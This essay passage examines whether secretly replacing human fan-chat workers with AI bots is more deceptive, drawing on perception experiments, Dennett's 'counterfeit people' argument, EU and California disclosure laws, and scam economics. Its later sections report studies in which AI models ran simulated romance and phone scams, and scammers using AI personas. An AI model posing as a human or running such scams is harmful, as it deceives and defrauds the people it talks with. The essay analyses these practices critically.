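In November 2023 the technology site Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews by people who did not seem to exist. One of them, Drew Ortiz, had a biography about his love of the outdoors and a portrait that was for sale on a website of AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, said that AdVon Commerce had supplied the articles and had assured it that humans wrote and edited them, sometimes under pen names to protect the writers' privacy. Futurism's sources said that AI had produced at least some of the text. The publisher took the articles down and ended the partnership.

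The reviews would fail the three tests even if humans had written them, though the supplier evidently thought that would help. A reader choosing a volleyball would still have believed that an outdoorsman called Drew Ortiz had picked it out for him, when no such man existed. Nobody of that name could approve the text or answer for it, and the experience behind the recommendation was made up.

Pen names can be respectable. Readers know that some novelists use them, and the name still belongs to the real person who wrote the book. A reviewer's biography, however, gives readers a reason to trust the advice, so an invented biography attached to a pen name is a false credential, much as an invented medical degree would be.

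If AI wrote the reviews, there might be a further problem, since a human writing under a pen name could at least have tried the ball. But the supplier's defence relied on the idea that a practice becomes acceptable when humans do it. People who object to AI chatters but not to human ones rely on a similar idea.

### How people judge human and AI ghostwriters

Vanderbilt's students were reacting to AI, so their response doesn't show how they would have reacted to a human ghostwriter. Experiments can compare the two, though not all of them do. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six preregistered studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people who had given various tasks to AI. Participants thought worse of these people, especially when the task was personal. According to Collins, in *Using AI for love letters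 can backfire, new study finds*, the harshest judgments were for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and they persisted even when the writing was good and the person admitted using AI. Using AI to write a recipe or plan a schedule attracted far less criticism.

In their abstract, Claessens and colleagues attribute the disapproval to reduced effort, which makes people who use AI seem less authentic and less caring. The abstract doesn't mention a comparison with people who pay a poet or ask a friend. But if effort is what matters, people should judge a man whose friend secretly writes his wedding vows about as harshly as one who uses ChatGPT.

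Four smaller studies did compare the two, and they mostly support this. ScienceBlog's *AI can help write a message to a friend* describes one, by Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei, in which 208 adults imagined writing to a close friend called Taylor about burnout, a conflict at work or an upcoming birthday. The researchers told everyone that Taylor had drafted a reply, then told some that Taylor had revised it alone, others that AI had helped, and others that a member of an online writing community had helped. People who heard about the AI thought Taylor's conduct less appropriate and felt less satisfied with the friendship than people told that Taylor had revised the reply alone. People who heard about the human helper reacted just as negatively, and both groups thought Taylor had made less effort.

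In *The illusion of empathy*, Dorigoni and Giardino (2025) had 120 participants read about Anna, who was in hospital either after having a baby or because she was terminally ill. Her friend Roberta had sent her a warm note with flowers, and participants rated how authentic the note was on a five-point scale. They rated it again after the researchers revealed who had written it.

| Who wrote Roberta's note | Authenticity before | Authenticity after |
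|---|---|---|
| Roberta | 3.83 | 4.35 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 2.08 |
| The florist, a stranger | 3.80 | 2.15 |

The florist's note lost about as much as ChatGPT's. Ratings of respect fell by 1.02 points for ChatGPT and 0.75 for the florist, but with 40 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance. ChatGPT did cause the steepest declines on average, as Dorigoni and Giardino stress, but the more striking result is how badly the florist did.

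In five experiments by Givi and colleagues, hundreds of people imagined sending heartfelt messages, and they felt guiltier about messages written by AI than about ones they wrote themselves. Having a friend secretly write the message caused just as much guilt. A card with a printed verse caused none, which fits the idea of an accepted convention, because everyone understands that the sender only chose the verse. Guilt is a poor measure of what a recipient loses, but the senders do seem to have recognized that secret ghostwriting deceives the recipient in a way that a printed card does not.

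The best-known comparison is by Draxler and colleagues, who studied whether people credit their ghostwriters. In their first study, 30 people made postcards from an imaginary trip to New York, some by hand and some with the language model GPT-3, and published them on a website. Participants tended to say that the AI's texts belonged to the AI. Yet for each method that used the AI, at most seven of the 30 named it as an author. The researchers call this gap the AI Ghostwriter Effect.

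Their second study, in December 2022, had 96 participants. Each received two postcards and was told that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha the other, though GPT-3 had written both. Participants then picked the authors from a list that included their own name, the AI and Sasha. Seventy-one of the 96 credited the AI, and 79 credited Sasha.

Draxler and colleagues present this as a clear difference, with a test statistic of 31.92, but that number cannot come from these counts. Their test counts only the people who treated the two ghostwriters differently. If the human got eight more credits than the AI, the statistic can be at most 8 and could be as low as 1.5, which would not be statistically significant. So people may exploit an AI ghostwriter slightly more readily than a human one, but this study is weak evidence for it. The study also covers only writers who put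 texts on a website, not people writing postcards to friends who expected them.

In the same study, 63 of the 96 participants said that texts written with a human ghostwriter's help should have to be marked, and 59 said the same of texts written with AI. Their reasons differed more than their answers. People who wanted Sasha's name on the postcard talked about hurt feelings, credit and intellectual property, while people who wanted the AI's name there talked about transparency and what the reader ought to know. Replacing a ghostwriter with AI may therefore remove one reason for disclosure, fairness to the ghostwriter, but the reader still has a reason to be told. In a fan chat, the reader's reason was always the more important one, since chatters probably don't want public credit.

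The experiments suggest that people accept help from human staff in official messages and are much less comfortable with AI there, but that in a friendship they object to any hidden helper. A fan chat comes from a company, but the fan sees a private conversation with a woman he likes, so the results about Taylor and Roberta are probably the better guide to how he would feel. If so, the nothing-new argument is roughly right about fan chats, but it does not defend the agency, because the human version was already as unwelcome as the AI one. The evidence is thin, because the groups were small, the friends were imaginary, and failing to find a difference between a florist and a chatbot does not show that there is none.

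### Whether recipients suspect AI

AI writing can count as an accepted convention only if recipients expect it. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested whether they do. In late 2024 they asked 647 Americans to read an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a friend, an application from a nanny, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague, and ChatGPT had written all of them. The researchers told one group that Alex had written the email without AI, a second that AI had written all of it, and a third that it could be either. They gave the fourth group no information about this, as in ordinary life. Participants then rated Alex on ten qualities, such as sincerity and diligence, which the researchers combined into a score where zero is about the average across all participants.

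| What participants heard | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

People who were told nothing about who wrote the email thought as well of Alex as people who were assured that Alex wrote every word. Even participants who were told that the author could be either Alex or AI leaned heavily towards Alex. Zhu and Molnar estimated how heavily by treating that group's score as a weighted average of the scores for a human author and an AI one. The score fell by 0.26, from 0.39 to 0.13, compared with a fall of 1.33 when participants were certain that AI was responsible. Dividing the first drop by the second implies that participants put the probability that AI wrote the email at about 19%. This figure is rough because it assumes that people average their impressions in this way.

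About 46% of the same participants had used AI in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message to someone, yet on average they guessed that only 42% of Americans had ever done so. A practice can evidently be very common without being a convention, because people may do something themselves and still not expect it from others.

Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that a second experiment seven months later, with 654 people, gave the same result. It included an online dating profile, which is closer to the fan's situation, and a text message apologizing for a cancelled dinner. Heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else. Molnar told Dolan that people can outsource their writing with little risk of arousing suspicion, and that they have no reason to admit it.

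Fans might be warier than these participants. They are paying, some have read about chatters, and a long conversation offers more chances to notice something odd than a single email does. The researchers did not test live conversations. AI has also become much more familiar since mid-2025, and suspicion may have grown with it. But the claim that recipients now expect AI needs newer evidence about those particular recipients.

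### What disapproval proves

The drop from 0.39 to −0.94 is a poor measure of how wrong it is to send AI-written messages. The highest score in the experiment came from the people who knew nothing about the use of AI, so if approval decided what was right, the most ethical way to use AI would be to hide it well.

People can also disapprove of harmless things. Some early recipients of typewritten letters reportedly took offence, and nobody now thinks that typing a letter wrongs its reader. In the studies by Claessens and colleagues, participants thought badly of people who openly admitted using AI, so they were not reacting to deception. They inferred that these people were lazy or did not care. This may often be a fair guess, but it would be unfair to someone who struggles to write and spent an hour getting a chatbot to say what they meant.

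The ratings are better evidence about what people expect. They show that readers usually take a personal message as a sign of the sender's own effort, and that this matters to them. It is hard to tell whether a message deceives someone without knowing what they would otherwise believe. A sender who knows that readers assume this and passes off a chatbot's message as the product of an evening's thought is deceiving them about something they care about. The experiments supply the facts in this argument, but the claim that such deception is wrong is a moral one and needs a separate defence.

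Defenders of secrecy sometimes argue that disclosure punishes the honest, and they have a point. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a work email or a social media post and told them that a person, an AI or both had written it. Participants thought that writers ought to disclose AI use, but they trusted the text less when they learned of it. A sender who expects this has a good reason to keep quiet. A car dealer who would lose a sale by mentioning an accident also has a reason to keep quiet, but the buyer wants to know about the accident for the same reason, because it could change the decision to buy.

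People do seem to give some credit for honesty when they compare it with secrecy. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports that participants viewed open AI use more favourably than secret use when researchers asked them to compare the two directly. This comparison rarely happens in real life, because the recipient of a secret AI message does not know that AI was used.

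Fans' expectations will probably change. Speechwriting became an accepted convention because people gradually learned about it, and in ten years fans may assume that a popular performer's messages come from a program unless she says otherwise. Hidden AI chat would then deceive far fewer people, and an agency could fairly rely on that convention. But the agency can't use a future convention to excuse what it tells fans in the meantime.

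## What the recipient is mistaken about

The nothing-new argument assumes that it makes no moral difference who or what writes a message. The Ashley Madison case favours that assumption, because the women were fake whether a person or a bot wrote to the user. OnlyFans performers are real, and fans tell them things. A fairer test is to keep the words the same, change only the writer, and compare what the fan is mistaken about in each case.

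### One message from three writers

Suppose a fan has mentioned that his mother is in hospital. The next evening he gets a message from the performer's account: "Been thinking about you. How was your mum today?" The performer may have typed it, a chatter may have typed it after reading the previous shift's notes, or a program may have generated it from the chat history without anyone at the agency seeing it. The fan reads the same words in each case, and he probably assumes several things he would never think to spell out.

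| What the fan believes | Performer wrote it | Chatter wrote it | AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The performer wrote this | True | False | False |
| She knows about his mother | True | Usually false | Usually false |
| Somebody has read what he told her | True | True | False |
| Somebody would like to know the answer | Perhaps | Perhaps | Very doubtful |
| No stranger has seen his messages | True | False | Perhaps |

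The defenders of AI are right that the fan is equally mistaken about the performer whether a human chatter or a program writes the messages, since in both cases he wrongly thinks that she wrote to him and knows about his mother. But when a program writes them, he is also mistaken in thinking that a person is reading and answering what he sends.

The performer's column has a "perhaps" because she may have typed the question while watching television and not cared about the answer. She would then be misleading the fan about her feelings, as people often do, but not about who she is. The program does better in the bottom row, because a chatter is a stranger who reads the fan's private messages, and with a program there might be no such stranger. Replacing the chatter therefore gives the fan one new false belief, but may make true his old belief that no stranger reads his messages.

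Some uses of AI don't belong in the last column. A chatter may read about the mother before picking a suggested reply, unlike one who clicks through hundreds of drafts without reading about her.

### What a listener adds

A man who tells a friend that his mother is ill usually wants the friend to know. Writing it in a diary would not achieve this, even if it made him feel better. If a chatter reads his message, he has told somebody other than the person he meant to tell, but if only a program processes it, he has told nobody.

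A reply from a person also shows that somebody spent time on a fan that they could have spent on something else. A program's reply doesn't show this, because it can answer every fan at once. Chatters are paid for their attention, but so are nurses, and few patients think that makes a nurse's attention worthless.

A human chatter may also feel real concern for a fan. One who reads that a fan is thinking of suicide may be frightened for him and forget about the sales target. With an AI, the vendor can and should program a sensible response to such a message, but that response would come from an earlier decision about fans in general, and nobody would be worried about this particular fan.

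Online chess helps to separate a mistake about who someone is from a mistake about whether anyone is there, because players often know nothing about their opponents. Suppose a site promises a player "a human opponent" but secretly uses a chess program set to play at the same modest level. The player wasn't wrong about who his opponent was, since he had no idea. He could still reasonably feel cheated on finding out, because he thought he was playing against a person. Plenty of people enjoy playing against programs, but they know they are doing it.

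Monti and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about Replika, a companion chatbot. They argue that such software risks dehumanising its users because it draws out their emotions and attention where nobody can return them. Replika's users know that it is software, so if their argument is right, telling people about the AI would not remove the whole problem. Hiding it would still make things worse, because a fan who thinks somebody is there cannot properly decide how much of himself to put into the conversation, whereas a Replika user can.

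An agency can reply that its fans never had such a listener. Its chatters worked from scripts, served several men at a time and treated news of a sick mother as a chance to make a sale. This reply is strong and could be made stronger, since most people would rather have nobody hear a confession than have somebody hear it and use it to sell them a video.

But the reply works only to the extent that the chatters' attention was already worthless, and chatters differ. A Kenyan or Filipino worker who remembers a regular and asks after his mother out of curiosity gives him something of value, even if the agency wanted only the sale. The agency is also using its own treatment of the old job as an excuse for abolishing it. But where chatters were already just clicking on drafts, a fan loses almost nothing more when AI replaces them.

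Another reply is that some fans are paying for a fantasy and do not much care who supplies it. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) draws on an idea of Simone Natale's that gives this reply some support. Natale uses "banal deception" for deception that is part of how an everyday technology works, and says that users actively exploit their own capacity to be deceived. A fan who half suspects the truth and keeps chatting because he likes it would be an example. Narwane and colleagues admit that calling users complicit may seem harsh, and their purpose is to help people get out of such arrangements.

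This is a weak defence because a person can agree to one pretence without agreeing to another. A man who calls a sex line probably knows that the woman does not look the way the advertisement describes her, but he may still assume that he is talking to a woman. Similarly, a fan who happily pretends that a stranger is the performer has not agreed to pretend that a program is a human stranger.

I think the reply about privacy is the best of them. A fan may have sent pictures of himself or described things he has told nobody else, and a shift of chatters may have passed them round. If he learned that either chatters or a program might be reading his messages, he might well prefer the program. Whether the program protects his privacy depends on what the agency does with the chats. Unleash had staff watching its AI's conversations, and ChatPersona's founder trained his bot on chats that creators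 had shared, which presumably included the fans' side. An agency also cannot know that a particular fan would prefer a program without asking him, and asking would reveal the deception.

### Experiments that change the label

Experimenters can test how much a human presence matters to people by giving them a supportive message and changing only what they are told about its author. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had participants describe a difficult situation and receive a reply from either a person or an AI. The researchers separately varied which of the two they said had written the reply, so some participants were told falsely.

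People felt more heard after reading the AI's replies than after reading untrained humans' replies, but they felt less heard when they believed an AI had replied. USC (2024), the researchers' university, reports that the two effects roughly cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that, in the same experiment, people with accurate information about who had replied felt equally heard by either.

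An agency that uses a bot has a reason to hide it. Fans who know they are talking to a good bot would feel about as heard as fans who know they are talking to staff. Deceived fans may feel best, because they get the AI's more soothing prose and give it the credit they would give a human.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025, Nature Human Behaviour) reports nine studies with 6,282 people in which an AI wrote all the replies. Participants found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones after reading them.

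In the first study, each participant described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply supposedly written by either an AI or another participant. Participants rated replies labeled as human 0.34 standard deviations higher in empathy, on average, than replies labeled as AI. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant who believed a human wrote the reply would give a higher rating than one who believed an AI did about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

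The result was replicated in one small study. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, used a different AI model and had 272 participants left after excluding 76, mostly for failing an attention check. Replies labelled as human scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than those labelled as AI. Zhao's write-up gives two different pairs of averages, but in both, replies scored above 8 out of 10 under either label, and the human label led by 0.7 to 0.9 points. So the human label slightly raised ratings that were already high, a much less dramatic effect than the sharp drop in people's opinion of Alex when they learned that ChatGPT had written the whole email.

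The kind of message also matters. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that participants rated replies that only showed understanding almost the same whether they were labeled human or AI. The human label raised ratings when the reply expressed shared feeling or care. Fan chats are full of messages like "I missed you", which express feeling, whereas a message like "that sounds hard" mostly expresses understanding.

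Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human, and many chose to wait. Some waited just so that a person would read what they had written, without replying. They wanted somebody to know what they had written, and cannot have been hoping for a better-worded reply, since they would get none.

In these studies the "human" was a stranger, and participants knew it. The comparison is therefore close to comparing a chatter with a program, but without the lie about the performer. People valued the stranger more than the AI, which counts against the premise that it makes no difference whether a person or a program is writing.

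It is harder to reconcile with what Dorigoni and Giardino found, since Roberta's note lost about as much authenticity when a florist wrote it as when ChatGPT did. The most likely explanation is that Anna expected a note from a friend, so once it turned out that Roberta hadn't written it, it hardly mattered who had. Rubin's participants expected no one in particular, so they still valued hearing from a stranger. A fan is in Anna's position. Most of his disappointment would probably come from learning that he was never in contact with the performer, and learning that he wasn't in contact with a human at all would add less. This is a guess, because none of these experiments used fans.

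Recipients may also give little weight to a person who only supervises the AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, an experiment with about 350 people per label, participants read advice said to come from a human, an AI, or a human working with AI. They rated the AI-labeled advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathic than the human-labeled advice, and the jointly labeled advice 0.26 less. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that people who suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped with a "human" reply thought it less empathic. Zhao saw a tendency in the same direction, but in the smaller sample it could have been chance.

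People may be wrong about what is good for them. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, told participants the truth about who wrote each reply. In their first study, 152 people imagined 20 painful situations, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep. Each time they chose a card from a deck marked "HUMAN", with replies by student research assistants, or one marked "AI", with replies by ChatGPT. Across four studies people preferred the human deck, but when they picked the AI's replies they rated them higher and thought more effort had gone into them.

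The comparison may make the AI look slightly better than it is, because people rated only replies from the source they had chosen. It still shows that someone can prefer a human listener and be comforted more by a machine. But an agency that wants to help its fans doesn't need to overrule their preference in secret. People often set aside a preference when they have the facts, and a fan who knew that bots were more comforting could decide to talk to one.

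### When nobody scores lower

Sometimes hiding the AI, or at least leaving people unsure about it, seems to do no harm. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five simple games for money, in which players gain by trusting or cooperating with each other. ChatGPT could make one player's decisions, but the money still went to that player. Some participants knew whether they were facing a person's decision or ChatGPT's, and others did not.

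Dvorak and colleagues found that people were less trusting and less generous when they knew they were dealing with ChatGPT. In a game where a player can send money to a partner, who receives triple the amount and may return some, 62% trusted ChatGPT and 74% trusted a human. When dividing ten units of money with another player, people offered 4.53 on average if ChatGPT would answer for that player and 4.81 if the player would answer personally.

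| Who the partner was | Index |
|---|---|
| Known to be a human | 0.69 |
| Known to be ChatGPT | 0.65 |
| Unknown | 0.71 |

People who didn't know whether a human or ChatGPT was making the decisions behaved as if they were dealing with a human, and the index did not fall. They did so even though they expected other players to delegate decisions to ChatGPT, and players delegated 41% of them.

This is not quite a test of deception, because everybody knew that ChatGPT might be deciding, so they were uncertain and had no false belief. A real person on the other side would also win or lose money, and it made sense to be fair to that person whoever had made the decision. But a fan who comforts a program about its bad day has nobody to be fair to, except perhaps an agency.

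But suppose fans were like these players and nothing measurable got worse. The fan is as cheerful as he would have been otherwise, spends the same and sleeps as well. It may seem strange to say that the agency has wronged him.

Suppose a man living abroad pays a caretaker to put flowers on his mother's grave every month. The caretaker keeps the money and sends him an old photograph. The man is comforted each month and never finds out. He feels no worse and has lost only a fee he was happy to pay, but the caretaker has plainly wronged him. He wanted flowers on the grave, and he was comforted because he believed they were there.

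People can want to actually be heard, not just feel heard. The participants who were willing to wait for a silent human reader wanted somebody to read their story. If a researcher had taken the story, waited a while and thrown it away unread, the participants would have felt just as good but would not have got what they chose.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Rubin's co-author Anat Perry, makes the related argument that the value of empathy does not depend only on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy is worth having even if the child does not believe in it. The paper uses this to criticise people who dismiss AI empathy because recipients dislike it. But if care can be valuable to someone who does not believe in it, then believing in care that does not exist cannot supply everything that real care would.

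This argument applies only to people who want somebody to be there. A fan who wants amusing messages and wouldn't mind learning that a program wrote them has lost little. Similarly, the caretaker has done little wrong to a customer who only wanted the photograph. But the agency sends the message about the mother to make a man think that somebody cares, whichever kind of fan he is.

For many fans, then, the same words are somewhat more wrong coming from a program than from a chatter who reads and answers with some attention. This difference is smaller than the wrong of pretending to be the performer, which both commit. The difference disappears if the chatter barely reads the messages, and a fan who cares most about privacy could reasonably consider the human chatter worse.

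### Dennett's counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that programs posing as people did harm far beyond the person they fooled. In a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called them "counterfeit people" and compared them to counterfeit money, since societies punish counterfeiting severely because it undermines trust. He wanted to outlaw making them or passing them along. He also wanted manufacturers to build in a watermark, like the pattern that protects banknotes, with "horrific penalties" for anyone who removed it.

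Dennett argued that people predict what others will do by assuming they have beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance, and that they can hardly avoid doing the same with anything that talks sensibly. Companies and governments that control programs that talk this way can exploit this to hold people's attention and talk them into things. As the programs spread, he argued, people can no longer assume they are talking to a person. Citizens either get manipulated or stop paying attention, and democracy, which he thought depends on informed consent, fails.

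This makes the second error matter whether or not chatters were good listeners. A fan who discovers a chatter may stop trusting performers, but one who discovers a bot has reason to doubt that anyone is there the next time a stranger writes kindly to him, on any site. According to the British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Perry worries that messages may no longer seem sincere as people come to assume that AI generates all of them. Her team's results fit this worry, since people gave less credit to a supposedly human reply when they thought AI had helped.

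Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, answers that the comparison with money is weak. Forged coins mainly threatened rulers, who relied on controlling the currency, and sometimes helped trade where genuine coins were scarce. Parliaments abolished the death penalty for forgery once they held power, and society survived. Schliesser also doubts that democracy ever depended on well-informed citizens, and points out that powerful people have long controlled public attention. He takes the risk seriously but fears that people will overreact and build a surveillance society. A platform that made performers prove on camera that they were typing every message would be a small example of such surveillance.

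John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, grants Dennett more. He notes that people already fear powerful actors with armies of human helpers, and says AI allows greater control and scale. But he thinks many kinds of AI can manipulate people, whether or not the AI resembles a person, so he does not see the resemblance as the main threat.

Danaher also defends Dennett against a charge of hypocrisy. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if it is useful enough to treat it as having them, and critics asked what could be counterfeit about such a system. Danaher answers that having beliefs is not enough to make something a person. The same distinction applies to the message about the fan's mother. Someone could say that the program "knows" she is in hospital, because it stored the fact and used it, but the fan thought that a person knew.

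Dennett's prediction about civilization goes far beyond the evidence, and Schliesser's doubts about it are reasonable. But it is hard to reject the more modest claim that passing off programs as people harms those who write honest messages, because readers have a little less reason to believe them. Hidden chatters do the same harm, but mostly to performers who answer their own fans.

### Laws that apply only to the bot

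Lawmakers have adopted a mild version of Dennett's proposal. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Companies that break it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026), the duty is meant to help people recognise AI and to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation.

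A vendor would find it hard to use the exception for a bot posing as a performer. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* (2026) explains that under the Commission's guidelines, obviousness depends on whether an average member of the system's real audience could tell it was AI, and a vendor whose product works by seeming human cannot claim that its audience can tell. The notice has to appear in the interface at first contact, not just in general terms and conditions, which would rule out a disclosure like Ashley Madison's, buried in thousands of words.

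Three details limit what this does for fans.

- The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI falls on the provider, broadly the firm that develops the system. An agency that builds its own bot, as NEO Agency did, is a provider, but one that rents somebody else's is only a user of it.
- A vendor whose program drafts replies for a chatter can argue that it interacts with the chatter and not with the fan.
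- Providers must also mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, and since 2 December 2026 this has covered systems that were already on the market in August. A fan reading his messages would not see such a mark.

Agencies themselves must label deepfakes, including realistic fake pictures and recordings of a real person. They must label AI-written text only if it informs the public about matters such as politics or health. Under this part of the article, a cloned voice saying "good night" therefore needs a visible label, but the same words in a text message do not.

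California acted first, with a 2018 law that made it illegal to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California, intending to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. A person who discloses the bot is not liable. The law may not cover an agency that secretly uses a bot to sell a performer's videos, because it defined a bot as an account where a person is responsible for substantially none of the activity. If the performer posts her own photographs while software answers her messages, the account may fall outside that definition.

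The state's companion-chatbot law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is closer to the fan's situation. Operators must clearly tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They also need a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, which the fan-chat vendors lacked in 2024. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. A girlfriend bot fits that description well, but legislators were mainly thinking of apps that people open to talk to an AI, and an agency would probably dispute that it operates a companion chatbot.

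None of these laws requires an agency to say that a hired stranger is typing. A fan deceived by a chatter must rely on general laws against fraud and misleading sales, which usually require proof that the misrepresentation mattered to the purchase. Under the EU rule and the companion-chatbot law, failing to give the notice is itself a violation.

Requiring a notice for bots but not for human chatters is easy to defend if making fans believe someone is there when no one is counts as a further wrong, or if bots are likely to deceive more people. The laws don't prove either, since legislators were also responding to public alarm about AI. Oddly, an agency that doesn't want to put a notice on its bot can comply by going back to human chatters, and strangers will again read fans' private messages without the fans being told.

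A fan who is told that an AI is writing also learns that the performer isn't, so the notice does more than the law's wording suggests. Fans get no such notice when human chatters run the account, though pretending to be the performer is probably the larger part of the deception in both cases. A rule requiring disclosure whenever someone or something other than the performer is answering would cover both.

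## Scale and falling cost

Bots may deceive more people than chatters do, which is one reason to regulate them more strictly. If an agency starts writing to more people, or to different ones, after it switches to software, the second premise of the nothing-new argument is false. Whether the agency does this depends largely on what a conversation costs.

### What a conversation has to earn

Deceiving a stranger for money takes time, and the deceiver usually has to pay somebody for it. Contacting a person is worthwhile only if

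chance of success × gain > cost of the conversation.

Suppose a successful deception brings in $100 and each conversation costs $2 in a worker's time. The deceiver breaks even when 2% of conversations succeed. If software cuts the cost to 2 cents, the break-even rate falls to 0.02%, or one in 5,000. It then becomes profitable to target people whose chance of falling for the story is between 0.02% and 2%.

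There may be a great many such people. Imagine 100,000 strangers, of whom 1,000 are trusting enough that 5% of them would pay. The other 99,000 are harder to fool, and only 0.1% of them would. (All these figures are illustrative.)

| | Conversation costs $2 | Conversation costs 2 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate needed | 2% | 0.02% |
| People worth contacting | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Total cost | $2,000 | $2,000 |
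| People deceived | 50 | 149 |
| Profit | $3,000 | $12,900 |

The deceiver spends the same amount either way. About two thirds of the 149 victims come from the group that a deceiver with human staff would have ignored. That group had been safe because most people in it were hard to fool and finding the few who weren't cost too much, not because anyone was deliberately protecting them.

Cheap conversations also make it profitable to take small sums, so having little money no longer offers much protection. If one conversation in 50 succeeds, an operation that spends $2 per conversation must take $100 from each victim to break even, while one that spends 2 cents needs only $1.

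### AI-run scams in 2026

The hundredfold fall in the example is larger than the fall researchers have measured. In *Cheap Date?* (December 2026), Francis, Bright and Gallacher estimated what it costs to have AI run a romance scam. They built an imitation online world with a dating site, a social network and webmail, and had 19 AI models try the scam ten times each. A run was complete when the model emailed the target to ask for a bank transfer and supplied the payment details. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), 21 of the 190 runs got that far, all with open models, which people can download and run themselves. The leading closed models generally stopped earlier, and some smaller models were not capable enough to finish.

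A completed run cost about 20 cents in model fees. The researchers concluded that a capable open model could cut a scammer's operating costs by more than 90% compared with human labour, though scam centres that pay their captive workers almost nothing may save less. A fall of exactly 90% would lower the break-even rate in the example from 2% to 0.2%. Targeting the 99,000 would still lose money, because only 0.1% of them would pay. If costs fell by more than 95%, targeting them would become profitable.

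This study used programs designed to comply as its targets, so it measures a scam's cost but not its success rate. If only one real person in 1,000 paid, the fees at 20 cents a conversation would come to $200 per victim, which a scam that takes thousands of dollars would easily cover. Real romance scams last for weeks, which would raise the cost, though many people would drop out early and cost less.

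AI phone scams already cost this little to run two years earlier. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, a 2024 study, AI agents that could talk and use websites carried out simulated phone scams. The scam that transferred a victim's cryptocurrency took about two minutes, cost 12 cents and worked 40% of the time.

Low costs might also change which people scammers try to attract. According to EconoTimes, Francis and colleagues cite earlier work on why sending huge numbers of obviously dubious messages can be efficient. Sceptical people ignore them, so those who answer are the most likely to pay. This makes sense if a person has to handle every reply. If software handles the replies, scammers have less reason to put sceptics off and can presumably send everyone a plausible message.

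AI loosens other limits besides wages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of scams that combine a romance with a fake investment, points out that these operations house trafficked or coerced workers in compounds, which the police can raid. A scam run by language models would not need to house workers, so the police would have no such compound to raid.

Criminals are already combining people and software. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes how traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he posed as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, while supervisors with electric batons walked among the desks. He had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, using software built on American companies' AI models. According to records he smuggled out, he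 targeted some 50,000 people in one month, which is a new person every 26 seconds if he worked 12 hours every day. Although a human sat at the keyboard, nobody could do that job without the software.

In September 2026 KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reported that Anthropic, an AI company, had found scammers using more than 4,700 AI personas on fake dating apps to interact with 25,000 people. That is about five people per persona, a ratio that a firm could hardly afford if it paid staff to play each one.

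Lower costs affect fan chats less than scams, because scammers have to find their targets, while fans come to the performer's page. An agency that replaces 14 chatters with a bot on the same account, with the same subscribers, may only save their wages. The nothing-new argument's second premise comes closest to being true in that case. But a bot is also cheap enough to use on fans who spend too little to interest a chatter, and on accounts too small to hire anyone. Botly's $15 a month was less than the wage for a single eight-hour shift at $2 an hour, so a performer who had always answered 30 fans herself could afford to hand the chats to a bot, which would be an entirely new deception for those fans.

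### Adding up the wrong

The effect of all this on the practice as a whole is easier to follow with a rough formula:

total wrongness = (number of deceptive exchanges × average wrongness per exchange) + spillover

Spillover is harm to people outside the exchange, mainly through lost trust. No one can measure any of these quantities, so the formula only helps to keep track of what changes.

Replacing staff with AI mainly increases the number of exchanges, because each one costs less to write. It may also slightly increase the average wrong done per exchange, since some fans want a person to read their messages and no longer have one. But the average can fall instead. If an agency used to cheat people out of $30 each and now also cheats many others out of $1 each, it does less wrong per exchange but more in total.

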